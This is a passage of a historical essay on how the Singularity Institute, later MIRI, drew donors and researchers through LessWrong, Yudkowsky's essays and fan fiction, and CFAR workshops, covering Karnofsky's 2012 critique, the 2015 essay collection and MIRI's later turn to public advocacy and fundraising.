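| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $1,329,419 |

Contributions grew by about three-quarters between 2010 and 2013, but they fell in 2011, when LessWrong was already well established. Total income rose that year only because the institute earned more from its programmes, mainly the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on future technology. Total income for 2012 includes about $332,000 from selling assets.

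The growth in donations also began too early for LessWrong to have started it. Reinhart found that public support had risen notably from 2006 because of a few large donors. In 2007 Peter Thiel, Brian Cartmell and Robert Zahra gave $323,000 between them. Reinhart had expected to find many small donors instead.

The best evidence about individual donors comes from a survey that Muehlhauser described in MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014). MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first encountered it, and about 35 people answered. Of these, 21 came through Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong, and 4 through his fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

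Sixty percent is a large share for one man's blog posts, and the institute probably would not have found all 21 people without them. But the question was about first contact, and someone who read a post in 2008 might have donated only after hearing a talk at the Summit. The survey also left out everyone who read the essays and gave nothing. If almost everybody worried about AI in those years read LessWrong at some point, most donors would be readers even if the site had changed nobody's mind.

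It also counted people rather than dollars. Between March 2013 and February 2014, MIRI received $525,000 in the cryptocurrency XRP from Jed McCaleb, $250,000 from Thiel and $100,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Other individual donations, including employer matching gifts, totaled $690,000. The three men gave about 56 percent of the money from individuals. At least one of them, Thiel, had been giving since before Overcoming Bias existed.

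MIRI still found it very difficult to win donors who had not already spent a long time with ideas such as applied rationality, AI risk or effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources available. So it decided to send most new contacts to those communities before asking them for money. This was much the same as Yudkowsky's 2009 plan, except that LessWrong was now one of several places where a future donor might learn the basics.

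The fan fiction was another source of donors. Yudkowsky published it as a serial from February 2010 to March 2015. In it, Harry Potter, whose adoptive father is a scientist, investigates magic by experiment. Four donors out of about 35 is a small number compared with 21, but the serial had existed for only four years when MIRI asked, and the blog posts for seven. A story could also reach people who would never read an essay on probability. Some of them may then have gone on to LessWrong but still been counted under the story in the survey.

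### Rationalists or futurists?

In a December 2012 discussion of the institute's winter fundraiser, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser both explained why they thought the rationality work had been worthwhile. A reader had asked whether to give to the institute or to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a workshop organisation that had grown out of the institute that year. Yudkowsky leaned slightly towards CFAR. He wrote that he knew of no good way to find more money or core researchers for the institute without rationalists, and that he had spent years on other approaches "before LW started actually working". He replied that people who thought the institute could raise money without "all that rationality stuff" hadn't tried it.

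Muehlhauser wrote that people who found the institute through an interest in rationality were, on average, more useful to it than those who came through transhumanism or the singularity. He named several exceptions, including Thiel, Edwin Evans and Carl Shulman. As executive director he was well placed to judge, but he did not say how many people he was comparing or what he counted as useful.

The exceptions were also very important to the institute. Thiel gave $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 it brought in over the year before February 2011, as much as fifty donors giving $5,000 each. Evans helped fund matching drives, and Shulman was one of its main researchers. Muehlhauser could therefore have been right about the average even if the futurists brought in more money.

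Both men had reasons to think well of the strategy, because Yudkowsky had spent years on it and both were asking for donations at the time. Still, Yudkowsky had at least tried the direct approach himself.

### Karnofsky's objection

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, was the sort of reader the institute hoped for. In *Singularity Summit*, an early post on GiveWell's blog, he wrote that he knew about the subject only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and conversations with Vassar. He liked the community partly because so many of its members thought carefully about how to do the most good.

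In a February 2011 conversation, he told the institute he agreed that unfriendly AI was an existential risk and that building a friendly one first would be enormously valuable. But he doubted that the institute had the right team. According to GiveWell's notes, he asked for achievements that many people attempt and few manage, such as patents, publications or commercial products. He argued that if the staff had rare insight and general rationality, they should be able to turn them into something outsiders could recognise.

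The institute called this "a fair perspective as an outsider". It said it was trying to publish in academic journals, and that it had little to show because it had often changed direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had started a programming language called Flare and then decided it was the wrong problem. The institute was worried about patents and products because general advances in AI could help someone else build a dangerous AI. Karnofsky thought the institute could safely work on something like speech recognition or translation, and they did not discuss it further.

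He made his criticism public on 11 May 2012 in a LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He thought the institute had neglected the possibility of "tool AI", software that would work out answers and show them to people without acting on its own. He also wrote that the institute and its supporters seemed to believe they were more rational than other people, and that he knew of no compelling evidence for this.

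Supporters had pointed him to the Sequences. He had read most of them, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. But he did not think they proved that their author was rational, just as good essays about basketball would not prove that their author could play. Like Scott Alexander three years earlier, he wanted to see real-world results.

This was a serious problem for the institute's fundraising. Few donors could check its technical work, so they had to trust its staff's judgement, and many did so mainly because of the essays. Karnofsky's case also shows that a reader could accept most of the argument, including that AI was dangerous, and still not want to fund the institute.

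The replies conceded a good deal about management. Muehlhauser admitted that there had been "so little monitoring of funds" that someone stole about $118,000 before the institute noticed, according to Timelines. The theft was almost a fifth of the institute's receipts for 2009. An intern, Amy Willey, uncovered it within about two months of arriving, and she was chief operating officer by the following April. In a formal reply that July, the institute said it had won judgments against two former employees and recovered several thousand dollars. Having lost so much money before noticing, the institute was in a weak position to claim unusually good judgement in practical matters. Yudkowsky welcomed the critique as the second attempt at informed criticism of the institute, after Hanson's.

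In MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014), an anonymous donor wrote that conversations on LessWrong had persuaded them to give, and that they read the institute's papers afterwards mostly as a check. They said Karnofsky's critique was one of the biggest reasons they trusted MIRI, because they thought his suggestion about tool AI was plainly wrong and then saw Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky reject it for much the same reasons.

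The donor may have been right about tool AI, but they had learned about the subject from Yudkowsky's writing, so they would probably have found his answers convincing even if those answers were wrong. They knew this, and were uneasy about dismissing so many intelligent critics so quickly. After four months of thinking it over, they respected the opposing views more but had not changed their conclusion. Even then, they put off giving until MIRI's summer matching drive gave them a reason to act.

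## The 2015 book and MIRI's later change of approach

In December 2012, seven months after Karnofsky's critique, the Singularity Institute told its supporters that it had done enough movement-building to concentrate on research. Under its new name, MIRI, it worked mainly on the mathematics of how an idealised AI would reason and make decisions, and it left the teaching of rationality to the newly separate CFAR.

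Yudkowsky still believed that MIRI's long-term prospects depended on CFAR. This fits what he told donors that winter about needing rationalists. MIRI could rely for a while on people who had already read the essays, but someone had to keep training new rationalists.

### CFAR, 2012–2026

CFAR taught in person at retreats, where about 25 guests spent four and a half days in a shared house, taking classes and working on problems from their own lives. It charged $3,900 for a retreat. One staple was the trigger-action plan, in which a person decides beforehand what to do when they notice a particular cue. CFAR counted about sixty retreats of four days or longer between 2012 and 2020.

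Anna Salamon, who had recruited the institute's Visiting Fellows in 2009, co-founded CFAR and worked on it at Yudkowsky's suggestion. In a December 2025 fundraising post for CFAR, she wrote that it had hosted about 1,900 guests over the years. She said a large majority of donations before 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help in other ways. Some guests went to work at MIRI, though she didn't say how many.

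She had come to dislike how this worked. She wrote that she was frightened about AI all the time and judged guests mostly by whether they might do safety research, give money or spread the culture. She gave less attention to people with other skills. She thought the commenters on Overcoming Bias between 2007 and 2011 had broader interests and were less of a "school of thought" than the rationalists who came later.

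In 2009, Yudkowsky had answered the suspicion that he was recruiting by stealth by pointing out that he was also training supporters of other causes. That defense is harder to make for workshops where the instructors were sorting guests by their usefulness to one cause. Guests still learned general techniques, and many told Salamon that they had made their first real friends in years, but the teaching had become difficult to separate from the recruiting.

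CFAR became much less active after 2020. It returned in 2025 as "A Center for Applied Rationality", because it no longer wanted to look like the only one. CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* (2025) described that month's workshop as the organization's first mainline workshop since 2022. About two-thirds of the classes were old, but CFAR had stopped trying to recruit people for AI safety. Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director, said he would discourage his friends from going. He thought some of the staff had not reliably put participants' interests first, although he believed this had caused no problem for more than 95 percent of participants.

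The new CFAR has not yet shown that it can support itself. Salamon wrote that if it couldn't, she would close it rather than return to the old approach. CFAR missed its fundraising goal that winter but held a second workshop in January 2026. It announced another for 30 September to 4 October (CFAR, 2026).

### Seven years to grow a researcher

The idea of a rationality book went back to 2003. In *Penguicon & Blook*, a post from March 2008, Yudkowsky proposed to finish his long series of essays, compile them into ebooks of about 50 pages each, and print them all as a 500-page hardcover. He would then write a short popular book and look for an agent who believed it could be a *New York Times* bestseller.

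A commenter, Tom McCabe, asked what the book was for. He thought that people involved with the institute had already read the posts and that most other buyers would never help. Yudkowsky replied that "the obvious ulterior motive" was to hire researchers seven years after publication. They would have read the popular book as graduate students, then the long one, then a few dozen mathematics books. Hedge-fund traders who had started on the popular book as undergraduates would fund these researchers. He added that most of the people then joining the institute had read things he wrote ten years earlier, which he now considered garbage, so he needed new writing to attract future recruits.

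McCabe was not convinced. He argued that the old writing was mostly about transhumanism, which gave readers a reason to get involved, while a book about reasoning gave them none. He compared the book to Richard Feynman's published physics lectures. Plenty of physicists had read them, but he doubted that there would be noticeably fewer physicists if Feynman had never lived.

The first point is good. The comparison with physics is weaker, because students can study physics at any university, but in 2008 they had almost nowhere to learn about AI risk. Salamon has estimated that the whole field then had the equivalent of perhaps five full-time jobs, spread over about twenty people, so a book that produced five full-time researchers would have doubled it.

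### *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*

Yudkowsky did not write the short popular book, and he left a later attempt, *The Art of Rationality*, unfinished. In March 2015 MIRI published the essays themselves as an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. It contains 333 of them, arranged in twenty-six sequences and six books, along with five supplemental essays from Yudkowsky's website. Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited the collection and wrote an introduction to each book. Fifty-eight of the essays had never belonged to a named sequence. Bensinger left out 105 essays from the named sequences, including most of a series on what a good future would be like.

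The book runs to about 600,000 words, roughly the length of *War and Peace*. Readers could pay whatever they chose on MIRI's website, including nothing, or $4.99 on Amazon. One reader asked whether recommending the book to friends who were unlikely to pay would hurt MIRI. A staff member answered that it would definitely help, since an extra free copy cost MIRI almost nothing.

MIRI did not expect everyone to like the book. In *Announcement*, a post from shortly before the release, Bensinger explained that the title was meant to warn off people who wanted a self-help book or an academic text. He wrote that MIRI wanted to "filter for readers" who were interested in weird intellectual topics or at least tolerated them. He advised fans to recommend the book mainly to people who already cared about at least two of science, philosophy and mathematics.

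He also wanted to advertise it at the end of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Yudkowsky finished that same month. Readers of the story already liked his style, and one commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky might never have their attention again. (Another had worried that people who had just read one 2,000-page work by him might want a rest before starting an 1,800-page one.)

This was sensible for an institute that needed a few unusual researchers. But a book chosen to suit people like its existing readers will mostly attract more of them, and some of those readers noticed this. One had planned to buy copies for other people but decided against it, because the gift would probably achieve nothing and might spoil a later attempt. The preface and introductions seemed to address people who already knew the essays, and the book opened with an example about drawing balls from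 an urn. Bensinger agreed that the opening needed a better hook, but he thought that making the book work for religious readers would mean writing a new one.

In the preface, Yudkowsky listed his own mistakes. He thought the largest was failing to see that the hard part of learning to think this way is practising it, rather than knowing the theory. The second largest was using grand, abstract problems as examples instead of everyday ones. He also thought he had written too much about belief and too little about action, organised the posts badly, and been too openly scornful of ideas he considered stupid.

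The first three of the five mistakes are close to Scott Alexander's 2009 complaint about the lack of practical benefits. Yudkowsky defended the techniques then, but by 2015 he seems to have accepted that the lack was a defect in the teaching. None of the five concerns AI risk or whether the essays had brought MIRI the right people.

### The readers who went elsewhere

Yudkowsky had expected most of the people he taught to work on other causes, and surveys of effective altruists show that many of them joined that movement. In 2014, 39.1 percent of respondents said they had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, more than through any other source. By 2024, LessWrong's share had fallen to 7.7 percent of men and 3.6 percent of women. Personal contacts introduced 17.9 percent of the 2024 respondents, and 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, introduced 15.8 percent.

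A falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer people. In the comments under *EA Survey 2022*, by Willem Sleegers and David Moss, a reader asked whether the older sites had become worse at recruiting or whether there were now more ways to discover effective altruism. The percentages aren't enough to tell, and they also depend on where the organisers advertise the survey. In 2024, 8.4 percent of respondents named Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, as their first source. The figure fell to 4.6 percent when the researchers excluded people who had reached the survey through the blog. LessWrong's 39.1 percent in 2014 may be partly due to the same effect.

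LessWrong kept more of its influence on people who had already heard of the movement. The share who called it important for getting involved fell from 44.1 percent in 2014 to about 20 percent in 2017, and has stayed there since. The fan fiction also had a small but lasting effect. In 2022, respondents named it more often than any other book except those by the philosophers Peter Singer and William MacAskill, who helped to start the movement.

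This hurt MIRI less than it might seem, since effective altruists also fund and staff work on AI risk. But by the late 2010s, people who came to AI risk through effective altruism could work for or donate to many organizations besides MIRI.

### Going to the public

Yudkowsky estimated that preparing for research would take seven years, so someone who started with the 2015 book would have been ready in about 2022. But in December 2020 MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

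MIRI decided to ask governments to halt the development of advanced AI. In *Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), it prioritized policy and communications over research. It thought that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems want what people want, was very unlikely to succeed in time. The public's response to warnings about AI had also surprised it. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt to training large new AI systems, and the article was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. He had noticed that many people with no background in the subject reacted quite sensibly when they first heard about the danger.

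Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the new priorities. In a note to the update, she argued that research was still what MIRI did best in the longer run, and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and AI companies would do more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

The public's reaction is some evidence against what Yudkowsky told Baez in 2011, that an audience had to learn about scope insensitivity before it could take AI risk seriously. But a reader in 2007 had little besides Yudkowsky's argument to go on, while the audience of 2023 had used ChatGPT and had seen the heads of leading AI companies sign a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

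MIRI was also making a different claim. The old case multiplied a possibly small probability by billions of lives, and scope insensitivity makes that kind of argument less persuasive. In *Communications Strategy*, published in May 2024, MIRI (2024) wanted policymakers to understand that AI smarter than people would kill everyone, "including their children", if its goals were wrong. People can care about that without learning to reason about large numbers, but they do need to believe that it is likely, which was the part of the argument that Hanson and others had disputed in 2008.

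MIRI's new request was also easier to meet. In 2008 Yudkowsky wanted readers who would spend years preparing to solve the problem themselves. To support a halt, a voter or senator only has to be persuaded that nobody is about to solve it. So MIRI planned mostly "101-level material" for policymakers, their advisers and the general public. It still valued technical audiences, whom it called its biggest advocates and the best judges of its arguments. When hiring writers, it had found it easier to explain AI risk to a good writer than to teach good writing to someone who already agreed with MIRI.

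One of the projects in that document was a short book for general readers, with a detailed online reference for anyone who wanted more. It was much like the 2008 plan for a popular book that would lead people on to a long one, but the subject was now AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out in September 2025. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose what a system will end up wanting. They use the comparison with evolution and sweet foods again, but the reader doesn't have to study bias or probability first.

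MIRI (2025) reported that the book had reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, seventeen years after Yudkowsky first hoped for a bestseller. Interviews with the authors drew millions of views, and members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the effect confidently. It had spent far more producing and promoting the book than it earned from sales.

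Reviews were sharply divided. Clara Collier, in *Asterisk Magazine*, found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier work but much less coherent, with premises they never fully explained. She also complained that the argument had hardly changed since 2008, even though AI had changed. Her complaint about unexplained premises is that the book skips steps, which Yudkowsky himself had warned against in his essay on inferential distances. MIRI put many of the missing steps in the online supplement, but most people who hear an interview won't read it.

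MIRI has been much franker about its failed research than about the years it spent on rationality. Its January 2024 update says that from about 2006 to 2012 it mainly tried to establish communities concerned with existential risk and general problem-solving, such as the rationality community. The update lists this as one of several phases and doesn't say whether it was worth doing. Salamon was more critical, writing in 2025 that she had come to doubt the methods she used at CFAR and in recruiting for MIRI, because they relied too much on getting many people to adopt the same views.

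In December 2025, MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years, which was the first large test of donor support for its new approach. MIRI didn't know how many of its old supporters would pay for public advocacy. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), individuals gave $1,802,437, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched $1.6 million of that. The total of about $3.4 million was the most MIRI had ever raised in a fundraiser, but well short of its $6 million goal.

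About 350 people gave. The 195 new donors gave an average of about $3,500 each and supplied only 38 percent of the money, while the 155 returning donors averaged about $7,200. Edwin Evans was among those who gave roughly $5,000 or more. In 2012, Muehlhauser had named him as one of the useful people who came through futurism.

Two gifts in early 2026 totaled more than seven times what all 350 earlier donors had given. An anonymous donor who wanted to complete the fundraising goal gave $2.9 million. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and for years one of the main funders of effective altruism, gave $10 million.
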